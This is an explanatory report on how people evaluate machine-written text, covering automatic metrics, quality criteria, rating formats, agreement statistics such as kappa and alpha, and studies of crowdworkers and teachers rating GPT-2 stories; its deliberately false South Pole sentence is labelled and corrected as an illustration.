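# How people evaluate long machine-written text for fluency, relevance and factual error

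## What annotators are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of generated text, people called annotators read what a computer program wrote and judge it under instructions. This practice is part of natural language generation, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that produce text. It has become harder as language models have moved from single sentences to stories, summaries, biographies and long answers. Some annotators are crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are experts with relevant training. Before an evaluation starts, researchers have to decide which quality the annotators will judge and in what form they will answer. Afterwards, they have to find out whether the answers are reliable, and the usual first check is whether independent annotators gave the same ones.

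### Why word overlap is not enough

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers have long tried to score text automatically. Most automatic metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input, and give a higher score the more closely the two match. The two best known are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization. Both count the words and short sequences of words that the output shares with the reference.

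Counting the words an answer shares with a reference can give a misleading measure of its accuracy. Suppose the question is who first reached the South Pole, and the reference answer is "Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, five weeks before Robert Scott." One program answers, "Robert Scott reached the South Pole in December 1911, five weeks before Roald Amundsen." This is false, even though all 14 of its words occur in the reference, as do 11 of its 13 pairs of neighbouring words. Another program answers, "The Norwegians won the race; the British party arrived more than a month later." This is true, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the".

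More references would help here, but only up to a point. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of two decades of criticism of evaluation practice, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam argue that a limited number of references cannot cover the range of good outputs, and that comparison with references gets less reliable the more open-ended the task is. A task is open-ended when many very different outputs would be acceptable. For example, two good stories written to the same prompt may have hardly a phrase in common.

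Kryscinski and colleagues (2019) had annotators rate machine summaries of 100 news articles for content and for language, and ROUGE scores did not correlate significantly with either rating. Sun and colleagues (2019) found that, up to a certain length, a system can raise its ROUGE score by writing longer summaries, even when they are worse. Even so, every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. BLEU is still useful in machine translation, where it helps developers compare versions of a system.

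Newer metrics compare numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words. Kaster and colleagues (2021) showed that several of these metrics can still give high scores to sentences that share words but differ in meaning, as in the Scott and Amundsen example. Other metrics are trained on human ratings, and some researchers now replace the annotator with a language model (an LLM judge) that gives a score from 1 to 5. These may do much better than BLEU, but researchers still need human judgments to train or check them, so the quality of those judgments still matters.

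### Fluency, relevance, factuality and faithfulness

The false answer could continue for another sentence: "Robert Scott reached the South Pole in December 1911, five weeks before Roald Amundsen. When the Norwegians arrived, they found a British tent with a letter inside."

Fluency is how grammatical and natural the language is, regardless of content, and this passage is fluent. Relevance is how far a text addresses the prompt, the question or the main points of its source. The passage is also relevant, since it answers a question about who came first with an explorer and a date. Factuality is whether the statements are true of the world, judged against a stated body of evidence. The passage fails badly on factuality, because Amundsen arrived in December 1911 and Scott in January 1912, and it was Scott's party that found the tent and the letter. A reader who did not already know this could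 not tell from the prose that the passage was wrong.

Faithfulness is whether a given source document supports the statements, whether or not they are true. If the program was asked to summarize a school essay that mixed up the two explorers, the passage could be faithful but false. Conversely, a summary of a short article on Amundsen's voyage might correctly add that Scott died on the return march, but this would be unfaithful if the article never mentioned it. Maynez and colleagues (2020), whose scheme Gehrmann and colleagues describe, distinguish two kinds of unfaithful statement. An intrinsic hallucination distorts something in the source, as when a "former London mayoral candidate" becomes a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, though the addition may be correct.

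There is evidence that the qualities can vary separately. Graham (2015) reanalyzed ratings from a 2004 summarization contest and found almost no correlation between a summary's language quality and how well it covered its source, although summaries did need decent language to reach high coverage. Annotators do not always separate these qualities, though. Gillick and Liu (2010) found that crowdworkers' scores for overall quality followed their scores for language much more closely than experts' scores did. If annotators are asked only "how good is this?", their scores may therefore reflect mostly fluency, which the South Pole passage has plenty of.

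### Names that change their meaning

These four words have the meanings above from here on. In the research literature they do not have fixed meanings at all.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) covers 165 papers from the specialist conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019, and splits them into 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. The papers used 204 different names for what they measured. Many of these were duplicates, and Howcroft and colleagues standardised them into 71 criteria, based on the definitions and the questions that annotators saw. A worse problem was that a single name could cover many different things. Papers that used the word "fluency" fell into 15 groups according to what it referred to. Some used it for grammaticality, others for readability or likeness to human writing, and several for a mixture.

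The figure of 71 depends on the team's judgment. When team members independently labelled the same papers, they agreed poorly on which criterion a paper had measured, scoring between 0.12 and 0.25 on a coefficient where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement did not clearly improve after they rewrote their guidelines. Much of the problem was that the papers left out basic information. Of the 478 evaluations, 98 were reported without the name of the quality being judged, 279 without its definition, and 311 without the question that annotators answered.

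*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) extended this work into a taxonomy called QCET, with 114 criteria drawn from 933 evaluations. The count rose from 71 to 114 in five years because the newer surveys also covered automatic metrics and the whole of language processing, including speech and translation.

To test whether two evaluations measure the same thing, they ask what makes one system better than another in each. In one study, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system, and in another, 200 people searched the web. Both studies counted a system as better if its users finished sooner, so they measured the same quality despite their other differences. Three papers from 2020 that all report "fluency" fail this test. One asked annotators to judge fluency without defining it, one defined it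 as being grammatical and syntactically well formed, and one also required the text to be logically correct, so it isn't safe to compare their scores. QCET separates grammaticality from fluency, which it defines as how well a text flows, so that a reader can take it in without stumbling. This report uses "fluency" more broadly to cover both.

QCET also sorts criteria by what the annotator has to look at. Judging fluency requires only the output, judging relevance and faithfulness also requires the input, and judging factuality requires outside evidence. Belz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of factuality, and the difference matters in several later cases. For "Factual Truth", annotators try to establish what is true, and may have to sort out contradictory sources. For "Relative Factual Accuracy", they treat one source as correct and check the text against it. A biography that matches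 its chosen source can still do badly on Factual Truth if that source is wrong or out of date.

### Answer formats

The form in which annotators answer limits what a study can find out, however careful they are.

On a Likert scale, annotators rate a text by picking a point on an ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5. (Strictly, the name belongs to scales of agreement with a statement, but researchers use it loosely.) Scoring outputs one at a time is the most common approach. Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 evaluations that did this and 72 that compared outputs with each other. It is quick and gives every system an average score, but readers cannot tell from a 3 where the fault lies, and one annotator's 3 may be another's 4. The step from 2 to 3 may also differ in size from the step from 4 to 5, although 68 of 85 papers in one survey analysed their ratings as if the steps were equal. When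 annotators score several qualities in one sitting, the scores tend to move together. Novikova and colleagues (2018) found that using a separate task for each quality reduces this but costs more.

In pairwise comparison, the annotator chooses the better of two texts and doesn't have to decide what a 3 means. Belz and Kow (2010) recommended preferences over rating scales for roughly that reason. It is less clear whether the switch changes the outcome, since two later studies that Gehrmann and colleagues cite found that scores and comparisons put systems in much the same order. A comparison also doesn't show how good either text is, because an annotator must pick one even if both are dreadful. It may not show the reason for the choice either. An annotator who has to choose between the smooth false answer about the Pole and a clumsy true one, with no further instruction, must decide alone whether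 truth matters more than style, so the preference partly reflects the annotator's own priorities.

Yes/no questions, such as "Is this sentence true?" and "Did a person write this?", are the easiest to count. But they don't allow for degrees, so an answer that gets the date of Amundsen's arrival wrong by a day receives the same "no" as one that swaps the explorers. Nearly all the answers are also the same when the text is decent, which makes agreement harder to measure, as the worked example below shows.

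Researchers who want to know what went wrong in a text can ask for error spans. The annotator marks each faulty stretch of text and labels it with an error type from a fixed list, called an error taxonomy. The best evidence that this can change conclusions comes from machine translation. For several years, annotators in the field's annual competition scored each translation from 0 to 100, and human translations often scored below machine output. When Freitag and colleagues (2021) had experts mark individual errors instead, the human translations ranked higher. The annotators changed along with the format, so the result can't be credited entirely to the format. Error spans also have weaknesses. An omission leaves no text to mark. Two people may notice the same error but mark different words. In the South Pole answer, one might mark both names and another the whole sentence. A text that is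 dull throughout can also have no marked errors. Belz and colleagues make a related distinction between correctness and goodness. For correctness, errors can be counted, and a text with none is as good as it can be. For goodness, nobody can say in general what the best possible text would be.

In the last format, somebody splits the text into clauses, or into atomic facts (short statements that each carry one piece of information), and annotators check each unit separately. This makes it hard to skim past an error and produces a proportion that readers can interpret, but the proportion depends on how the text is split. The first sentence of the false passage can be split into four statements: Scott reached the South Pole; Scott reached it in December 1911; Amundsen reached it; Scott was five weeks ahead of Amundsen. The first and third are true, so the sentence scores 50%. If it is split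 into two statements, that Scott reached the Pole in December 1911 and that Scott was five weeks ahead of Amundsen, it scores zero. Unit-by-unit checking also doesn't measure qualities of the text as a whole, such as whether a story is coherent or an important point is missing.

Detailed annotation is expensive. In one exercise that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, annotators who marked factual errors under a tightly specified procedure agreed well with each other, but each took 20 to 30 minutes to annotate a 300-word text, and annotation cost about $30 per text.

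### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read the same sentences and mark the ones they think are wrong. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sentences on which they give the same verdict. But two people who mark sentences at random will also agree some of the time, and very often if both mark almost nothing.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

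kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that the two annotators could achieve, and the numerator is how much they did achieve. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Chance agreement is estimated by multiplying, for each label, the share of items that one annotator gave that label by the share that the other did, then adding up the products.

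Now let the two annotators read 100 sentences. Each marks 5 as wrong, and 2 of those are the same sentences.

| | B marks it wrong | B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A passes it | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 sentences, so raw agreement is 94%. By chance they would both pass a sentence 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both mark it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. The counts also show low agreement on which sentences to mark, since both annotators marked only 2 of the 8 sentences that at least one of them marked.

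If each annotator marks 50 sentences instead of 5, with 47 in common, they still disagree on 6 sentences and raw agreement is still 94%. But chance agreement is now 50%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, thought it a defect that kappa can differ so much for the same raw agreement. In their example, two annotators agree on 90 items out of 100, and kappa is 0.80 when the labels split evenly and −0.048 when 95% of the labels fall in one category. They wanted to conclude that agreement was substantial in both cases, and they proposed reporting a second figure alongside kappa, twice the raw agreement minus 1, which ignores how the labels split. For both versions of the 100 sentences, where raw agreement is 94%, that figure is 0.88.

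Artstein and Poesio defend the low value in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, people can agree often without doing so. They also show that when one label is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. In the example that is 2 out of 5, or 0.40, close to the exact 0.37. Their argument seems the better one for marking errors, because the errors are what the study is looking for, and an annotator who passed all 100 sentences unread would agree with A on 95 of them. Still, a kappa of 0.37 doesn't make the 92 sentences that both annotators passed suspect. A paper that prints the counts next to the coefficient lets readers see both the low agreement on errors and the high agreement on passed sentences.

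Cohen's kappa also has the odd property that, for the same raw agreement, it rises as the annotators' labelling habits diverge. This happens because it estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own habits. Di Eugenio and Glass give two tables with 65% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.27 where the annotators use the labels about equally often, and 0.42 where one uses a label 75 times and the other 40 times. Artstein and Poesio see some sense in this, since a "buy" recommendation is more convincing from an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst than from two optimists. But most studies are meant to find out whether a new set of annotators would produce the same labels, and for that purpose Artstein and Poesio recommend a coefficient that estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

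Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among any number of annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two out of three annotators mark a sentence as wrong, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item counts as one third. The measure also suits crowdwork, where different people may judge different items. Its name is misleading because it extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. A paper that reports "kappa" without further detail might mean Fleiss' or Cohen's, though in practice the two usually differ little.

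Neither of them can tell a near miss from a flat contradiction. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is as much a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha repairs this by working with disagreement in place of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha can be used with several annotators and when some answers are missing. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared differences, a common choice for numerical scores, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, while a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts as 16. Different choices of distance give different alphas for the same data.

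For numerical scores, alpha compares how much the scores vary within each text with how much they vary overall, so a narrow range of scores lowers it. Suppose two annotators rate four stories and always differ by one point. If two of the stories get a 1 and a 2, and the other two get a 4 and a 5, alpha is 0.825. If two get a 3 and a 4, and the other two get a 4 and a 5, alpha drops to 0.125. The annotators still differ by one point, but the stories now differ less from each other. The low agreement among story raters reported in the next section may therefore partly reflect a narrow range of scores.

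Many computational linguists judge agreement by a rule from Klaus Krippendorff, the content analyst who developed alpha. Values above 0.8 are good, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff offered the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.8 a pretty low standard. Medical researchers often use a much more lenient scale, on which the 0.37 above would count as "fair". Cohen pointed out that agreement above chance means little in itself. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", and many papers report no agreement at all.

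### Agreement is not correctness

The coefficients measure reliability, which is whether annotators working separately from the same instructions produce similar results. Validity is whether those results capture what the study set out to measure. Validity requires reliability, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But reliable results can still be invalid. For example, two annotators who were both wrongly taught that Scott won the race will agree that the South Pole passage is correct.

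Agreement is also easy to inflate. Annotators will agree more if they discuss their answers, or if they are long-standing colleagues of the researcher who know the study's aims. Artstein and Poesio point out that such agreement doesn't show that anyone else could reproduce the labels from the written instructions. Krippendorff advises using at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently under instructions that don't change once the work has begun.

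Low agreement is harder to interpret, because its possible causes call for different remedies. Researchers tend to suspect carelessness first, especially among crowdworkers, who earn little and have reason to hurry. Some of this apparent carelessness probably stems from the instructions and pay that requesters provide. Huynh and colleagues (2021) examined language-processing tasks on Mechanical Turk and found flawed, vague or insufficient instructions in 28% of the studies, and workers rated 35% of the requesters as paying poorly or very badly.

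Unclear instructions can lead even careful annotators to disagree. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty evaluations whose question mixed two or more qualities, such as "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Two annotators can both follow that instruction and still give different scores, because one gives more weight to grammar and the other to readability. The researchers' own labelling of papers shows how much guidelines can matter. Their agreement on what type of rating scale a paper had used was 0.08 under their first written guidelines and 0.39 under the next version, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the labelling scheme also changed.

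Some disagreements will remain after any rewriting because the annotators want different things from a text. Kryscinski and colleagues asked people to pick the sentences of a news article that most deserved a place in its summary. On average, a majority agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. Relevance in a summary depends on what a reader cares about, so these disagreements may not have been mistakes. Even grammaticality, which looks objective, can depend on the annotator's dialect. Amidei and colleagues (2019) reviewed ten years of agreement figures and argued that researchers cannot remove much of this variation and should not try.

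Artstein, in a chapter on annotator agreement, warns that a single overall coefficient may hide the effects of difficult items, complex labels and differences between annotators. He recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject an annotation scheme. A researcher who cleans the data by dropping every annotator with low agreement removes the careless ones, but also anyone whose dialect or taste differs from the majority's. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) found that merging the answers into one label per item also leaves some groups of annotators under-represented, and they recommend that researchers publish each annotator's answers separately.

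## Crowdworkers and English teachers rating stories on a five-point scale

Researchers often evaluate a story generator by paying crowdworkers to score each story from 1 to 5 and averaging the scores. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested how well this works in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate open-ended text, copied the most common set-up, and added human-written stories as a check. The machine stories came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that usually wrote grammatical sentences but often strayed from the subject within a few lines, so the researchers expected the human stories to score higher.

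### How the study collected its ratings

The prompts and human stories came from a Reddit forum where people post short prompts and others reply with stories. One prompt concerns ten legendary dentists who review every toothpaste, nine of whom are hunting the tenth. The researchers picked 200 prompts at random and took one human story for each. They then trained GPT-2 further on stories from the same forum and had it write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story at the end of a sentence so that none ran past 150 words. This kept the lengths comparable, but raters saw only the opening of many stories and could not judge how those plots worked out.

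Workers rated each story on grammatical correctness, coherence (how well its sentences fitted together), relevance to the prompt, and likability (how enjoyable it was). Only the ends of the scale had labels, "lowest" and "highest". Three workers rated each story, for 20 cents a story or 35 cents a pair. In the main experiments they had to live in an English-speaking country and have at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

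Nobody could take part in more than one experiment. This stopped workers from rating the same story twice, but it also meant that when the two kinds of story were in separate experiments, different people rated each kind.

### Apart and side by side

These are the mean scores:

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, day 1 | Human only | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
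| Crowd, day 2 | Human only | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd, day 3 | Human only | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd | GPT-2 only | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2 stories gave them ratings similar to those other workers gave human stories. Karpinska and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers fail to distinguish the two, which is slightly too strong. The human stories scored significantly higher on coherence and relevance on day 1, relevance and likability on day 2, and coherence alone on day 3. But no gap exceeded 0.31 points, and a researcher who had collected ratings of the human stories only on day 3 would have reported that GPT-2's stories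 were as relevant and likable as the human ones.

Comparing ratings from different groups of workers could even have put GPT-2 ahead of the human writers. Workers outside the main English-speaking countries gave the human stories an average coherence rating of 3.45, significantly below the 3.82 that the other workers had given GPT-2's stories.

The ratings changed when a new group of workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt and rated both. GPT-2 scored 2.70 for relevance against 3.49 for the human stories, and it was also clearly behind on coherence and likability. The two stayed level on grammar. Most of the change was in GPT-2's scores, with relevance falling 0.74 points from the experiment in which workers rated human and GPT-2 stories separately.

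The researchers attribute this to calibration, or how raters decide what each point on the scale means. A worker who sees only wandering stories may give a 4 to the one that wanders least. The same story may get a 2 when shown next to one that follows the prompt. Pairing also helps because each worker's strictness affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. But it may exaggerate differences, since people shown two texts together could look for a contrast. Pairing did not improve agreement on individual stories, where alpha ranged from −0.04 to 0.20.

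### Different days and hurried workers

The first three rows of the table show ratings of the same 200 stories, collected under the same qualifications and at the same time of day. Likability still rose from 3.37 on day 1 to 3.73 on day 2, a larger difference than any between human and GPT-2 stories in the separate ratings. Agreement on relevance fell from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.02 between the same two days. New workers rated the stories each day, so the shifts may be due more to the workers than to the day.

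Some crowdworkers barely read the stories. Mechanical Turk records how long each task takes, but these times are inflated because workers often open several tasks at once and do them in turn. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. By this measure, one worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had a median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time.

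The researchers then removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, a cutoff they considered lenient. This discarded about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, it raised the coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry requirements would not have kept these workers out, because requesters rarely reject work and nearly everyone has a high approval rate. When workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings still failed the time test.

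Reading time is also a flawed quality check. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept 148 responses. Of these workers, 41.5% said they do something else until a task's minimum time has passed, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the speed is humanly impossible. Thirteen seconds to read a 150-word story and give four ratings probably meets that standard. A long time is much weaker evidence of care, since it may include time spent on other things. The check therefore seems most useful for catching the very fastest workers, and only if the requester doesn't announce a threshold in advance.

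### Three English teachers

For comparison, Karpinska and colleagues recruited three English teachers from their own networks and paid each $125 to rate all 400 stories through the same interface. The teachers did not see GPT-2's stories and the human ones side by side, but they rated GPT-2's 2.54 for relevance and the human ones 3.82. They also rated GPT-2's stories lower on coherence and likability, and about equal on grammar. Three more certified teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also rated the human stories higher on those three qualities and about the same on grammar.

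The teachers had far more practice than the crowdworkers, as well as more expertise. They rated all 200 human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. In interviews they said that they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their scale, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two. By the time the teachers reached the GPT-2 stories, they had a firm idea of what a 4 looked like, so they could compare those stories with the human ones almost as if they were side by side. The study had no crowdworkers with similar practice, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of practice. The fixed order is another weakness, because if the teachers became stricter over time, that alone would have lowered GPT-2's scores.

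One sentence in the paper makes the contrast between teachers and crowdworkers look larger than it was. It compares the teachers' GPT-2 scores with crowd means of 4.11 for coherence, 3.71 for relevance and 3.37 for likability, but those are the crowd's day 1 means for human stories. The crowd's means for GPT-2 stories are 3.82, 3.44 and 3.42. The teachers therefore rated GPT-2 only 0.09 points lower than the crowd did for coherence. They found a larger coherence gap between human and GPT-2 stories mainly because they rated the human stories higher. For relevance, they rated GPT-2 much lower than the crowd did, by 0.90 points.

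The teachers slowed down on the GPT-2 stories, from about 70 seconds each to 87. Nobody had told them that a machine wrote these stories, and they spent time trying to work out what the author meant. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge and relevance the easiest, because many of the stories quickly strayed from the prompt.

Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork group. If a researcher has to throw away 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings, crowdworkers are no longer cheaper than the first group of teachers.

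### Disagreement among the teachers

The teachers' agreement was also low. Their alphas for the human stories were 0.19 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence, 0.25 for relevance and −0.01 for likability. Their alphas for the GPT-2 stories were 0.54 for relevance, but only 0.17 for coherence and −0.07 for likability.

Two of the three teachers later met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, leaving out likability as too subjective. They first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, which exposed a simple lapse in the first ratings in about a fifth of cases. After discussion they agreed in about 80% of cases. Sometimes one teacher had lacked background knowledge that the story relied on. In other cases, one had marked slang down as bad grammar while the other accepted it because it suited the prompt. The remaining disagreements arose because one teacher was stricter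 than the other.

A line in the instructions about slang would have prevented some of this, and the teachers asked for a standard rubric. However, agreement reached after a discussion doesn't show that two other teachers would have settled on the same scores.

The remaining alpha, for grammar on GPT-2 stories, was 0.00, which is chance level. The three English teachers' scores still can't have differed by much, because the mean was 4.56 out of 5 and nearly all the scores were therefore 4s and 5s.

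The standard deviations show what happened. They were 0.62 for grammar and 1.49 for relevance. If alpha uses squared differences, the expected disagreement is twice the square of the standard deviation, and the observed disagreement is that figure times (1 − alpha):

| GPT-2 stories, teachers | Expected disagreement | Alpha | Observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2 × 0.62² = 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
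| Relevance | 2 × 1.49² = 4.44 | 0.54 | 2.04 |

Taking square roots gives a typical difference between two teachers of about 0.9 points on a story's grammar and 1.4 points on its relevance. Alpha is zero for grammar, even though the teachers were closer on it, because the stories varied a lot in relevance but hardly at all in grammar.

The alpha of zero means that the scores can't show which GPT-2 stories were more grammatical than others. They still support the claim that GPT-2's grammar was good overall, because that claim depends on the mean score. A reader who saw only the alpha might wrongly reject that claim too.

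### What averaging assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that averaging ratings can misrepresent people's preferences even when every rater reads carefully. They use utility theory, the part of economics about how people value outcomes, to model a text generator as a lottery in which each story is a prize. Under this model, ranking generators by average rating requires several assumptions about the raters.

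One assumption behind averaging ratings is that the steps on the scale are equal, which the previous section questioned. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averages can mislead even if the steps are equal, because raters must round. Suppose a rater privately values stories on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and always rounds up. Every story from system X is worth 3.9, so each gets a 4. Half the stories from system Y are worth 3.1 and get a 4, and the other half are worth 4.1 and get a 5. The rater values X more, at 3.9 on average against 3.6, but Y has the higher average rating, at 4.5 against 4.0.

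Rounding of this kind can shift the gap between two systems by at most one point. When crowdworkers rated human and GPT-2 stories side by side, the gap in relevance was 0.79, small enough for rounding to reverse the ranking. The teachers' gap of 1.28 was too large for rounding alone to do so. A reversal also requires the values to fall in a particular pattern, and the proof doesn't show how often they do.

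Average ratings can also mislead because some people don't judge a system by its typical output. For example, a rater who prefers system X to system Y may refuse to use either if someone adds the same small share of offensive stories to both. The rater then no longer prefers X, although X still has the higher average rating.

The last assumption is that different people's scores are comparable, although one rater may be stricter than another. Boutilier (2003) proved that such scores can be combined if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same values. A translation study can nearly meet this condition by showing raters one correct and one hopeless translation, but nobody can supply the best possible story for a study of stories.

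Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking annotators to compare systems directly. Each annotator reads several outputs from two systems, then gives the percentage chance that one is the better writer. The researcher averages these percentages and tests whether the average differs from 50%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this with 90 crowdworkers, who each read stories written for five prompts by four sizes of GPT-3 and by humans. They expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, and human writers to the smallest model. They expected no preference between human writers and the largest model, because an earlier study had found that people could not tell the two apart. The new question produced all five expected results, while averaging five-point ratings produced two.

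The score of five to two is encouraging but overstates the difference. In two of the three failures, the ratings favoured the larger model, but not significantly. In the third, they favoured the largest model over human writers, but the difference was significant only at a lenient 10% level, and it counts as a failure only if people equally like texts they can't tell apart. The new question also doesn't measure how much better a system is, and it requires annotators to be comfortable with probabilities. Average ratings are still usable when the gap is large and the same people rate both systems. When the gap is small and different people rated each system, this argument and the shifts between days are both reasons to distrust the averages.

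### Selecting workers who agree

One remedy for careless crowdworkers is to test them first and keep the good ones. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried this for ratings of summaries. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had approval rates of at least 99%. The workers had to rate three summaries on six qualities and make at most one mistake, judged against the researchers' own answers. They also had to pass an attention check, which 62 failed. The 26 who passed the whole test could go on to a task of about an hour, and 12 finished it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12.

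Eight of the selected workers completed all the items in a new task, which was to compare the information in pairs of summaries, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.534. Among 276 unselected workers, alpha was 0.080. Keeping only the 25 unselected workers who had spent long enough reading and done at least three items hardly changed that figure, so selection improved agreement far more than this filter did.

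It is much less clear that the selected workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. Scores from the language model GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the same experts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee correct answers. Until someone repeats the comparison on a larger sample, the case for selecting workers is that it removes careless ones and produces consistent scores, though these may not match an expert's.

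### Crowd ratings since chatbots

Karpinska and colleagues published in 2021, before chatbots were in everyday use. A worker can now paste a story into a chatbot and copy the four scores it returns. Most of the recent evidence concerns written answers, where chatbot use is easier to spot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers they believed a language model wrote. That figure could be too high, because researchers who worry about the problem may have been more likely to reply, or too low, because some of the other 56 may have missed such answers or never looked for them.

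Estimates of how often online respondents use language models differ widely between studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly found evidently machine-written answers, in up to 45% of submissions. Some respondents had pasted in remarks about not experiencing confusion the way humans do. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 people on the research platform Prolific, in which nearly a third admitted to using language models for some of their survey work.

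Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a more reassuring result from a study of 13 survey providers. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outsiders cannot inspect. The study also looked mainly for programs that fill in whole surveys unaided, so many people could still have consulted a chatbot despite the low rate. Either way, Mechanical Turk looks like a poor place to collect ratings now.

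Workers who use a language model are harder to catch when they submit ratings than when they submit written answers, because a number has no writing style to check. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that needs only the labels. The researcher has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, a worker gains points for agreeing with another worker on the same question and loses points for agreeing across different questions. Someone who only copies the model gives much the same answer throughout a group, so the gains and losses cancel. Workers who read the questions agree for reasons that the model's answers don't capture, so they gain more points than they lose.

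The check worked well on simulated cheats who copied or guessed some of their answers. It would probably work less well on story ratings like those above, because it depends on honest workers agreeing. When crowdworkers rated only GPT-2 stories, their agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.02 and 0.11.

Workers who consult a model before deciding on a rating may also distort the results. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people shown a model's suggested labels adopted many of them. They were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels as a whole moved towards the model's. If a model's suggestions influence the ratings of model-written stories, the evaluation becomes partly circular.

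Some researchers hire experts instead of a crowd. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of model writing, used 36 people hired as writing experts, most with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences. For each instruction, two annotators each scored all nine model texts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, far above the figures for stories on Mechanical Turk. But they were also paid more, over a dollar a text instead of 20 cents, and could compare nine texts at once, so their expertise may not be the main reason for the higher agreement.

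## Readers guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text

Researchers can ask readers to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a story, then count how often they are right. Researchers can check these guesses because they know who wrote each story, but they can't check a coherence score of 4 out of 5 because a story has no true score to compare it with. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. If readers do no better than chance, researchers call the text human-like, though this result doesn't show that it is as good as human writing.

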